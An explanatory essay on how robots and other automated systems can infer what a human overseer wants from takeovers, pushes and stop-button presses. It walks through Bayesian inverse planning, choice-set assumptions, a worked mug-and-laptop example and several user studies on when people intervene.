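# What a human takeover or correction communicates about preferences

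## What happens when a person takes over from a machine?

People who supervise robots, self-driving cars and other automatic systems sometimes step in while the system is working. They grab the wheel, push a robot's arm aside, press a stop button or rewrite a draft. Each of these acts is an *intervention*, and the person who watches and may step in is the *overseer*. An intervention deals with the immediate problem, but it also gives some information about what the overseer wants. A branch of robot learning tries to extract that information so that the machine will need less supervision next time.

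*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a desk. The arm's path runs over an open laptop. The owner sees that the coffee could spill and pushes the arm round the laptop by hand. The arm then continues and sets the mug down.

The robot could learn nothing from the push. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe this as the usual practice in robot control. The arm gives way while the hand is on it and returns to its planned path once the hand lets go. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, like an accidental bump, so the owner has to push again on the next trip. Losey and colleagues argue that people mostly push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the goal the robot should have had.

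However, it is not obvious what the push shows about the owner's preferences. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. The owner might have cared about any of these. Even if the robot knew that the owner was concerned about the laptop, it would not know why the owner chose that particular movement. The owner may have picked the best route for the mug, the quickest way to get the arm away from the laptop, or a large movement that the robot could hardly miss.

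### What there is to record

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, break an intervention into four parts, which fit the mug case. The first is what the arm did before the push, which was to lift the mug and head for the laptop. The second is the moment the person stepped in. The third is the behaviour that the push replaced, the rest of the planned path over the keyboard. That part never happened, so it is in the record only if the robot saved its plan. The fourth is the detour the person made instead.

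Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 interventions from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. They infer only that the person preferred their detour to the rest of the robot's plan. The detour may not be the path the person would have chosen from the start, because by the time the owner intervenes, the mug is already close to the laptop and they can only recover from there.

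Most of a supervised run contains no intervention at all. In a pilot study by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised a simulated robot for about 200,000 recorded steps, of which roughly 40,000 were steps under human control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that the quiet stretches carry feedback too and that most methods ignore it. An overseer who could have stepped in and didn't has, in a way, passed judgement on what the machine was doing. (Or was looking elsewhere, or was still making up their mind: Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while.)

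A well-equipped system can log nearly all of this. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built an interface for supervising a two-armed mobile robot during household jobs. At every time step, their software saves what the robot observed, the command it executed and the action it proposed. During human control, the proposed action can be quite different from what the human did. The software also labels each frame as part of an original demonstration, as human control, as autonomous running, or as one of the 15 frames just before a takeover. Although they record all of these frames, they retrain the robot only on the original demonstrations and the frames under human control.

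Interventions also differ in how much information they give the learner. In a *takeover*, the person controls the machine for a while. In the driving experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human took control by turning the steering wheel and kept it until they pressed a button to hand it back. This gives the learner a whole stretch of human actions and a second decision, to hand back control, that a push or a stop lacks. It gives less information about the behaviour the human replaced. After a few seconds, the human has steered the car into situations that its own plan would never have reached, so comparing the human's driving with that plan becomes rather hypothetical.

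A *correction* changes the machine's behaviour in a particular direction, as when someone pushes a robot arm or edits a text. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) say that a person demonstrates by guiding the arm through the whole task, and corrects by pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of a motion. The learner can use the robot's original plan as a full record of the replaced behaviour, but it has only a fragment of the new behaviour, since the person touched the arm for about a second at one point on the path. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes one way to fill in the rest, which is to bend the planned path smoothly until it passes through the point the person pushed the arm to, while holding both ends fixed. The resulting detour depends partly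 on the person's push and partly on this bending rule.

A *stop* ends the behaviour without showing an alternative. The learner knows what the robot did before the stop, when the overseer stepped in and what the robot had planned to do next. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between two futures, one where the robot carries out its plan and one where it stays where it is from then on. The overseer preferred the second, but the learner can't tell from the stop whether they would have liked some third future much better than either.

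These kinds overlap in practice. The mug's owner might stop the arm and then guide it by hand through the whole job, which Bobu and colleagues also allow for.

### States, rewards and values

To explain how to infer what the owner wants from a record like this, we need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. A *state* is the situation at one instant, which for the arm means the angles of its joints and the positions of the mug and the laptop. An *action* is something the machine can do in a state, such as a small movement of those joints. A *policy* is the rule the machine uses to choose an action in each state. The rule can involve chance, so the same state can lead to different actions at different times.

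A *reward function* is a numerical description of how much the overseer wants each outcome or behaviour. Losey and colleagues write theirs as a weighted sum of features of the task, such as how upright the coffee stays or how high the mug travels above the table, minus a term for the effort the person spends on pushing. They assume that the person knows the weights and that the robot has to estimate them from the pushes.

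*Value* is the total reward expected from a state onward, or from an action in that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The difference between reward and value matters for interventions. Suppose the mug is ten centimetres short of the laptop. The reward at that instant may be ordinary, since nothing bad has happened yet, but the value is low because the current policy is about to carry hot coffee over a keyboard. Under a policy that was about to turn aside, the same state would have a high value. So when the owner pushes the arm at that instant, they are responding to a forecast, which could be wrong because the arm may have been about to turn anyway.

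### Four readings of the same act

To use a push to improve a policy, a designer must also assume something about how the overseer's preferences lead to interventions. Such an assumption is a *reading*, and four readings recur in the research.

On the penalty reading, an intervention counts against whatever the machine did just before, and the machine learns to act in ways that make interventions rare. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of minus one to the step that leads to an intervention and zero to every other step.

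Under the demonstration reading, the person's actions after taking over are examples of good behaviour, and the machine learns to do the same in similar states. Kelly and colleagues trained their driving policy this way, adding to its training data only the actions the human took while in control.

If an intervention is read as a constraint, it marks some behaviour as unacceptable and leaves the machine free to choose among the rest. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) expressed this as a constraint on the machine's estimates of value, and its system learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving.

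If we read the takeover as a message, the person chose this act because of what the learner would conclude from it, so the alternatives they passed over are also evidence. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people who were showing a task to someone else took different paths from people who were just doing it, and that these paths were sometimes longer or looping.

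The table sets out what a learner would conclude under each reading.

| Reading | Old behaviour | New behaviour | Behaviour never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Bad, with the blame starting at the last step before the intervention | No conclusion; the machine does not copy it | Fine, so long as it brings on no intervention |
| Demonstration | Usually ignored | Right for that state | No better than what the person did |
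| Constraint | Unacceptable | Acceptable, though perhaps not the best | Open, unless it leads to something unacceptable |
| Message | Wrong in the respect the person meant to point out | Chosen to make a point, so possibly exaggerated | Partly settled by what the person could have done and didn't |

Working methods often blend these cases. For instance, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, copy the person's action and also record that it was better than the machine's. Their software then predicts the states the machine would have reached had it carried on, and assumes that the person's action would have been better in the first several of those states too. This assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead the software predicts. A swerve that was right when the person took over may be wrong two seconds later.

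Researchers also differ in how they treat periods when the person does not intervene. Kelly and colleagues leave these periods out of the training data, while Luo and colleagues keep them and assign a reward of zero. Spencer and colleagues treat the absence of an intervention as feedback.

### One record, several machines

Luo and colleagues give an example in which this choice makes a large difference to what a car learns from the same log. The safety driver of an autonomous car slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that learns by copying the driver will learn to brake hard when a collision is about to happen. A car that learns from the penalty has a reason to avoid getting into that position, which they consider a much better lesson.

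In the mug example, by contrast, the demonstration reading could easily be more useful. Under the penalty reading, the robot learns that the path over the laptop was bad but learns nothing from the detour. Next time it might go round the far side or linger at the edge of the desk, and the owner would have to step in again to rule those out. The demonstration reading gives it a usable route at once. But if the owner had shoved the arm half a metre clear of the laptop to make the point, a robot that copied the shove would take the same needlessly wide detour every time. If the robot instead took the shove as a message about the laptop, it could keep a sensible distance, even after somebody moved the laptop to the other end of the desk.

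Stops alone leave the machines even more room to diverge. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show this with a simulated lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. The overseer stops the craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground, so the lander can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never going near the ground. When trained with the method of Luo and colleagues, which in this setting aims only to avoid interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues instead used the stops to define a set of permitted policies, and chose among those by staying close to the *prior policy*, the one the lander had before it learned from any interventions. That policy was poor but contained some useful information about the task, and the lander trained this way landed.

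## How can one takeover support different conclusions about what the person wants?

Suppose the robot carrying the mug has saved its own plan, the moment the hand arrived and the detour that followed. Its software can infer a preference from this record by *inverse planning*. For each thing the owner might want, it estimates how likely this push would be if the owner wanted that, and it favours the ones that make the push likely. The method is called inverse because ordinary planning starts from a goal and finds actions. It assumes that the person chose their actions roughly well.

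The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. The *prior* is how probable each candidate preference was before the push. The *likelihood* is the probability of the push if that candidate were true. Multiply the two for each candidate, scale the results so that they add up to one, and you have the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after the push. For a candidate w:

P(w | push) = P(push | w) × P(w) ÷ (the same product, added up over all candidates)

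Most disagreements about how to interpret an intervention are disagreements about the likelihood, because that is where a designer has to say how preferences turn into pushes. The usual choice is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option | w) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option the person had)

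The number β sets how reliably the person picks good options. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With β at 1, an option that is better by one unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, so people make mistakes but seldom terrible ones. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. They assume nothing else about how that person chooses, and a lower standard gives a lower β.

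Korkmaz and Bıyık's method improves the robot's policy, but that doesn't show that people grab robot arms the way the method assumes. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the method assumes people are Boltzmann-rational, and that nobody checked whether its model describes how the people actually decided.

### One formula, several choice sets

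The bottom half of the formula adds up "every option the person had". These options form the *choice set*, and it is rarely obvious what belongs in it. Jeon and colleagues propose treating almost any feedback as a choice from such a set, even when the person never thought of it as choosing, and call this *reward-rational choice*. The designer has to supply both the choice set and a translation from each option to a path the robot could follow, since a reward function can score paths but not a shove or a button press.

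| What the person does | What they chose among | The path each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the whole job | Every path the arm could take | That path |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the point the push reaches |
| Supplies an improved path | The robot's path and their own | That path |
| Stops the arm | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Staying put from then on, or finishing the plan |

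An act gives no evidence about whether the person values a feature that all their options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in it. From a demonstration, the robot could infer that the person wanted it to reach the goal, keep off the rug and not get the rug dirty. From a correction, it could infer only the two preferences about the rug, because every path the person could have pushed it onto ended at the goal.

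How a person chooses to intervene can also be evidence of what they want. An owner who hits the stop button could have pushed the arm instead, and Jeon and colleagues suggest modelling that choice with the same formula.

Researchers still use this framework, but they differ on what they compare a correction with. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback and treats a correction as a choice among all the changes the person could have made to the path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison between the corrected path and the robot's own. This difference substantially changes the conclusion about what the person wants.

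### The mug in numbers

Suppose the robot can take three routes across the desk. Each has a length and an exposure, meaning how much of the route puts the laptop at risk. The reward is minus the length, minus w times the exposure, so w measures how much the owner minds coffee near the laptop. At first, w is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 2.

| Route | Length | Exposure | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 0.75 | Reward if w = 2 |
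|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3.25 | −7 |
| B, past its edge | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2.75 | −4 |
| C, well clear of it | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

An owner who doesn't care about the laptop would prefer A, one who cares moderately would prefer B, and one who cares a great deal would prefer C. The robot's planner considers only path length, so the robot starts along A, and the owner pushes it onto B.

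The table shows what a learner with β at 1 would conclude from that push under five assumptions about it. The last column gives the route with the highest expected reward afterwards. Some rows don't add up to 1 because of rounding.

| Assumption about the push | w = 0 | w = 0.75 | w = 2 | Best route next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner chose B from all three routes | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.29 | B |
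| The owner found B better than A | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.52 | C |
| Only the decision to step in counts | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.60 | C |
| B must beat A, with no mistakes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | C |
| The owner is a teacher choosing a clear signal | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.10 | B |

A learner that treats the takeover as a demonstration would interpret it as a choice among all three routes. An owner with w = 0 would choose B with probability 0.24, one with w = 0.75 with probability 0.42, and one with w = 2 with probability 0.27. The prior is even, so scaling these probabilities to add up to one gives the posterior. Choosing B is evidence against w = 2 because an owner who cared that much would choose C 72% of the time.

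Without C in the choice set, the learner assumes only that the owner found B better than A. The three probabilities become 0.27, 0.62 and 0.95. The more the owner cares about the laptop, the more likely they are to prefer B to A, and nothing offsets this any more. The same push therefore now makes w = 2 the most likely value.

Wang and Fitzgerald compare the detour with the replaced plan in this way, using a slightly different curve. In their data, these comparisons were particularly useful for working out the person's goal.

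The next calculation uses only the decision to step in as evidence, not B. It assumes that the trouble of stepping in is worth one unit of reward to the owner. Subtracting A's reward and this one unit from the reward of the best route gives x, and the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), turns x into the probability of stepping in. For w = 0 the probability is 0.27, since A was already the best route and the intervention was a mistake. For w = 0.75 it is 0.38, because B improves on A by only half a unit, less than the trouble of intervening. For w = 2 it is 0.95, so an owner who steps in probably cares a lot.

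Stepping in suggests that the owner cares a lot, but going no further than B suggests that they don't care that much. If we multiply the probability of stepping in by the probability of then choosing B over C, the posterior is 0.30, 0.32 and 0.39, which is close to the prior. The two effects need not cancel like this in real data. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of a correction helped them infer the person's goal when they had only the start of the movement to go on, but it added little to a more precise estimate made from the point where the person let go.

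The hard constraint assumes that the owner compares B with A and never makes a mistake. B beats A only if w is above 0.5, so this rules out w = 0 and leaves the other two candidates equally likely. If the same owner had chosen from all three routes, the learner would be certain that w is 0.75, because B is the best of the three only when w is between 0.5 and 1, and 0.75 is the only candidate in that range.

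The teacher takes more explaining. Imagine an observer who sees a route and reasons as in the top row of the table. After seeing A, this observer would give the three values of w probabilities of 0.71, 0.27 and 0.01. After B, they would be 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29, and after C, 0.08, 0.29 and 0.63. The teacher knows the true w and wants the observer to get it right, so they choose each route in proportion to the cube of the probability that the observer would then give to the true value. (The cube is just a way to make the teacher fairly keen on being understood.)

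A teacher with w = 0 would nearly always show A, and would show B only 5% of the time. A teacher with w = 2 would nearly always show C, and would show B only 8% of the time. B is the clearest signal of w = 0.75, and a teacher with that value would show it 68% of the time. So a learner who sees B and assumes the owner is teaching assigns a probability of 0.84 to w = 0.75. An owner at either extreme would probably have shown A or C instead, so the learner treats B as evidence against both extremes.

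A pure penalty isn't in the table because it doesn't involve a likelihood. It lowers A's score and leaves B and C tied, and each value of w keeps its probability of one third.

These differences would change the robot's route across the desk. Because the reward is linear in w, the best route depends only on the average w. A is best when the average is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 1, and C above that. The five averages, in the order of the table, are 0.91, 1.29, 1.37, 1.38 and 0.84. Under three of the five assumptions, the robot therefore takes C, which the owner passed over. If the owner chose B on purpose, they will have to push the arm back.

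The same calculation works for a stop. Suppose the owner had pressed the button before the arm reached the laptop, and an undelivered coffee has a reward of −4. The choice is now between −4 and the reward of A, and the posterior is 0.04, 0.24 and 0.72. If an undelivered coffee has a reward of −6 instead, the posterior becomes 0.01, 0.08 and 0.92. The more the owner gives up by stopping the arm, the more they must care about the laptop. But the learner needs to know how much the owner gives up, and the stop itself doesn't reveal that.

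### Pushes on a real arm

A real arm has far more than three routes. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that one can't in general apply the reward-rational choice formula directly to feedback such as demonstrations, because the choice set may be infinite. Roboticists get around this by approximating the sum.

Losey and colleagues did this for pushes. In their full model, the person chooses among all possible pushes in a Boltzmann-rational way, and the score of a push is the value of what follows if the robot behaves well from then on. The model also covers the older practice of ignoring pushes, which amounts to assuming that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. The likelihood is then the same for every candidate, so the posterior equals the prior.

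The full calculation is too slow to run while someone has a hand on the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore bend the planned path in the direction of the push, treat the bent path as the one the person intended, and keep a single best guess of the reward weights in place of a whole distribution. What remains is a short rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

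Here α is a step size. If the push brings the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The robot then replans the whole route with the new weights, so a push near one obstacle can also change how the robot passes the next one. In a simulation of the coffee and laptop task, the learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path, without learning weights, needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

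The rule compares the bent path with the planned one. It doesn't depend on where else the person could have pushed the arm, so it is closer to the "B better than A" row of the mug table than to the choice among all routes. The robot can use the rule to work out which way to change, but how far to change depends largely on α.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm. The arm carried a cup and made one of three errors: it tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop. The researchers showed each person the correct path beforehand and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible. People used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with an ordinary compliant controller, and the robot's path was closer to the correct one (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, their ratings rose from 1.7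 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood them and from 1.25 to 5.1 for how little effort correcting it took.

Participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable, though (4.7 against 4.9). One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The test was also easy for the robot, because only one weight could be wrong in each task and the robot already knew which feature that weight belonged to.

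With more features, the rule above would also learn from accidental changes, such as tilting the cup a little while pushing it down. Losey and colleagues tried a second rule that updates only the feature that changed most. In a simulation, a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average under the first rule and 3.56 under the second.

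With twelve real people, the results were more mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the already correct angle but learned the height less well than the all-features rule. People felt they had less to undo with the one-feature rule, but the researchers found no significant difference in how hard or how long they pushed. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

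### Several pushes together

If someone pushes the arm several times, the simplest approach is to treat each push as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the likelihoods. This is valid only if the pushes are independent once we know what the person wants, and often they aren't.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag to go elsewhere without being squeezed or stretched, but they can hold only one arm at a time. When they pull one arm away from the wet patch, the arms come closer together and squash the bag. They then move the other arm to restore its shape. A learner that considers only the first correction will infer that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag.

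Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. They add up the rewards of all the paths the robots would have followed after each push, giving more weight to recent ones, and subtract the person's effort. For each candidate reward function, they compare this score with the best score possible with the same number of pushes. This treats the person as choosing a series of pushes, so the first push can make things worse in one respect if the next one corrects it.

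Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, doing five runs each, and the learner had to pick the correct reward function out of three. It was right 82% of the time when it scored the pushes as a sequence, 53% when it looked only at the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so treating the pushes separately was no better than chance. The group was small and accuracy varied a lot between people, but scoring the sequence did much better than the other two methods.

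The advantage of learning from the sequence of corrections, rather than from the final path alone, depends on the task. In an online experiment, 15 people steered simulated robots around a danger zone. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct the path almost completely. With two robots that had to stay in formation, they couldn't, and the final path was much less informative.

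### The wrong choice set

The learner usually has to guess the choice set, and may guess wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) classify these errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They found that the effect depends heavily on the kind of error, and that some kinds neither help nor harm on average.

In the mug example, a wrong assumption about the owner's options can mislead the learner. Suppose the owner cares a lot about the laptop (w = 2) but can't reach far enough to push the arm onto C, so they push it to B, the best option they can reach. A learner that correctly models the choice as between A and B should give w = 2 a probability of 0.52, while one that assumes C was available gives it 0.29. If the second learner also assumes that the owner never makes mistakes, it wrongly concludes with certainty that w is 0.75.

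Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove a general version of this. A robot that overestimates what a person could have done may, at worst, become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing, since a person with only one option would take it whatever they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend erring towards a choice set that is too small. They mainly have in mind people with disabilities who control an assistive arm with a joystick. If someone can't avoid spilling three quarters of the coffee, the robot shouldn't infer that they want to spill it.

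The robot can't wait for the person to show it everything they are capable of, because people who are trying to teach seldom show their worst options. In one example, a person can either tilt a cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the cup turned over. The robot therefore generates alternatives from the person's own demonstration by adding small errors, leaving out some joystick movements, or making the movements change less often. It then looks for a reward that would make the real demonstration better than these clumsier versions.

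In one experiment, ten students attempted three tasks that the joystick made very hard to do properly. In one task, moving the cup across the table also tilted it. The standard method, which assumes that people can demonstrate anything, learned to reproduce the students' limitations. The method with generated alternatives got closer to the correct weights and produced better paths.

However, a smaller choice set isn't always the cautious option. The proofs assume a person who never errs. In the mug example with β at 1, leaving out C when the owner could have chosen it makes the learner slightly more certain than before and moves it towards w = 2. The learner would then send the mug along C, even if the owner had considered C and decided it wasn't worth the extra distance.

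### A push that no candidate explains

Every candidate so far has been about the laptop, but perhaps the owner pushed the arm because the mug was about to pass over a sleeping cat, and the robot has no feature for cats. The robot can't discover this omission by applying Bayes' rule, because the posterior must add up to one across the candidates it has. One candidate may therefore end up more probable than the others even if none of them explains the push well.

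In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues estimate β along with the reward weights, whereas designers normally fix it in advance. The estimate is high for a candidate that makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal. If the behaviour looks random under every candidate, β is low for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot's candidates leave out. The robot can then ask for clarification, or ignore the push and carry on.

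For pushes, the method for estimating β has to be fast enough to run during contact. The software finds the gentlest push that would have made the same changes to the features the robot knows about. The more force the person used beyond this minimum, the lower the estimate of β. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and the person pushes mostly sideways. A much lighter push straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the person was probably correcting something other than height.

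To turn this estimate into a probability, they told twelve people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether each push concerned a feature in the robot's model. The robot then scales its learning by the probability that a push concerns such a feature. If that probability is zero, the weights don't change.

A user study, also with twelve people, compared this with a robot that learned from every push at full strength. In two of the four tasks, the robot had the feature people were correcting, and the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991 for the difference in distance from the correct path). In the other two, the robot lacked the feature, and the new method stayed significantly closer to the correct path (p = 0.001). People also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as any better at understanding what they wanted,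 which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push still doesn't learn what the person meant by it.

The test can miss a problem when two features go together. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their own bodies. The robot's model included efficiency, the table and the laptop, but not bodies, so its estimates of β should have been low. From one starting position, they were. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A larger set of candidate features makes this mistake more likely, because any single push is more likely to fit one of them by chance. Many varied pushes are needed to expose the mistake.

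False alarms happen too. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure was to drop straight to the table and stay there. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at a goal the robot already had a feature for, and the robot identified the goal clearly only when it combined all twelve. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that when β is low, their method can't tell whether a feature is missing or the person isn't choosing in the Boltzmann-rational way, so a clumsy push to protect the laptop could look just like a careful push to protect the cat.

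## When do people step in, and what does it mean when they do not?

The mug calculation assumed that the owner tends to step in when the best route beats the robot's by more than the trouble of intervening. Most methods for learning from interventions similarly assume that people have a threshold for how bad the machine's current action can be, and that they take over when the action is worse than that. If this is right, a takeover shows that the action was bad, and when nobody takes over, the action was good enough.

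Korkmaz and Bıyık built MILE around a careful version of this rule. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. You would probably step in, because you expect the robot to knock the jar off. If the jar were plastic, you might not bother. The decision therefore depends on what you expect the robot to do and on how much that would matter. You have to rely on an expectation because robots don't usually announce each movement before they make it. In simplified form, the model is:

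P(step in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and zero into one half. Suppose the person's own action has a value of 5, and they expect the robot's action to have a value of 3 if the jar is glass and 4.5 if it is plastic. If c is 1, they step in with probability 0.84 for glass and 0.31 for plastic.

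The robot can also learn from nobody stepping in, but only if stepping in would have been easy. With the same numbers, the person stays back 16% of the time with a glass jar and 69% of the time with a plastic one, so their staying back favours plastic by about four to one. If the person is across the room and c is 3, they stay back 84% of the time with glass and 99% of the time with plastic, and the robot learns almost nothing.

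This makes c important, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set it separately for each task instead of measuring it, and in their simulations they adjusted it to keep interventions below 30%. They tested the model's predictions on ten people supervising an arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. They acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see how a problem develops, and that it assumes people know fairly accurately what the robot will do.

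### Watching a weak robot and a strong one

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people have a fixed threshold for stepping in. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials. In each trial, the arm picked up a coloured shape and carried it to a board, and the person had to make sure it went into the hole of the matching colour. They could grab the arm and move it at any time.

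Half the participants supervised a weak robot, which would succeed in 25% of trials if left alone, and the other half supervised a strong one, which would succeed in 75%. In half of the failures the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half for a spot near the right hole. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the researchers had fixed its movements in advance, and everyone received the full bonus. Because the movements were fixed, the researchers knew how each trial would have ended without the person, which can't be determined from an ordinary log of interventions.

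The researchers also varied how the arm moved. It either took a short, direct path, exaggerated its path to make its goal clear early, or misled people by first heading towards holes it wasn't going to use. Ten people took part in each combination of robot and movement style.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the strong robot more and so correct it later than the weak one. They found the opposite for the direct and exaggerated paths. With direct paths, people corrected the strong robot when 14% of its path remained on average, and the weak robot when 5% remained. With exaggerated paths, the figures were 16% and 4%. People also corrected the strong robot in 9.8% of the trials where it would have succeeded on its own, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot.

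So the threshold for stepping in seems to depend on the robot's record. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have high expectations of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. But the averages include unnecessary corrections, which were more common with the competent robot, so they don't show that people noticed real errors sooner. The analysis of timing also treats about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make the differences look more certain than they are.

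An intervention was also weaker evidence of failure when the robot was strong. The strong robot had three times as many successful trials for people to interrupt, and they interrupted a larger share of them. As a result, roughly a quarter of all corrections to the strong robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than 1% for the weak robot. A few people may account for much of this gap. The rate of unnecessary corrections varied widely between participants, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the robots when they compared the share of unnecessary corrections person by person.

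The study only slightly supported another common assumption, that people trade precision against physical effort. People who pushed harder tended to place the arm more precisely, but the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.18, where 1 would be perfect, so a learner shouldn't infer much about how precise someone was trying to be from how hard they pushed.

### What an uncorrected trial meant

Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the corrections the weak robot needed and 2.8% of those the strong robot needed. We can use these rates in Bayes' rule to work out how often an uncorrected trial was really a failure.

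In 1,000 hypothetical trials with the weak robot, it is heading for failure in 750, and people leave about 85 of these alone. It is heading for success in the other 250, and people leave 245 of these alone. Failures therefore make up 85 of the 330 uncorrected trials, or 26%. For the strong robot, the same calculation gives 7 failures among 683 uncorrected trials, or 1%.

The paper also reports this share directly, as the "false omission rate", but those figures show the opposite pattern, with 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. However, these figures are incompatible with the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections in the same paper.

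The likeliest explanation is that the paper swaps the labels on the two measures. Suppose people really missed 4.1% of the corrections the weak robot needed and 7.1% of those the strong robot needed. The share of failures among uncorrected trials would then be 11.2% and 2.6%, which is very close to the 11.3% and 2.8% that the paper gives as missed corrections. The swap also fits the number of corrections better. The paper counts 1,411 corrections to the weak robot. The printed rates imply about 1,290, and the swapped rates about 1,390. For the strong robot the count is 539, against about 610 and 590. (The paper also uses the name "false omission rate" for a third measure, the share of corrections that were unnecessary, so a mix-up is quite plausible.)

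| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials heading for failure | 75% | 25% |
| Unnecessary corrections | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Missed corrections, as printed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, calculated from the printed rates | 26% | 1% |
| Missed corrections, if the labels are swapped | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, calculated from the swapped rates | 11% | 3% |

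If the labels are swapped, one of the study's main findings reverses. People would have missed more of the strong robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted. That difference would not be robust, because it disappears when the researchers exclude each person's first eight trials.

Under both the printed and the swapped rates, an uncorrected trial was more likely to be a failure with the weak robot than with the strong one, mostly because the weak robot failed so often. The advice to be more suspicious of silence about a competent robot therefore looks wrong. It is less clear how much a learner should infer from silence. Under the printed rates, people were about 9 times as likely to leave a success alone as a failure with the weak robot, and 32 times as likely with the strong one. Under the swapped rates, the figures are 24 and 13. Silence is good evidence of success in all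 four cases, but a robot that ignores how often it normally fails will still overestimate the chance that an uncorrected trial succeeded.

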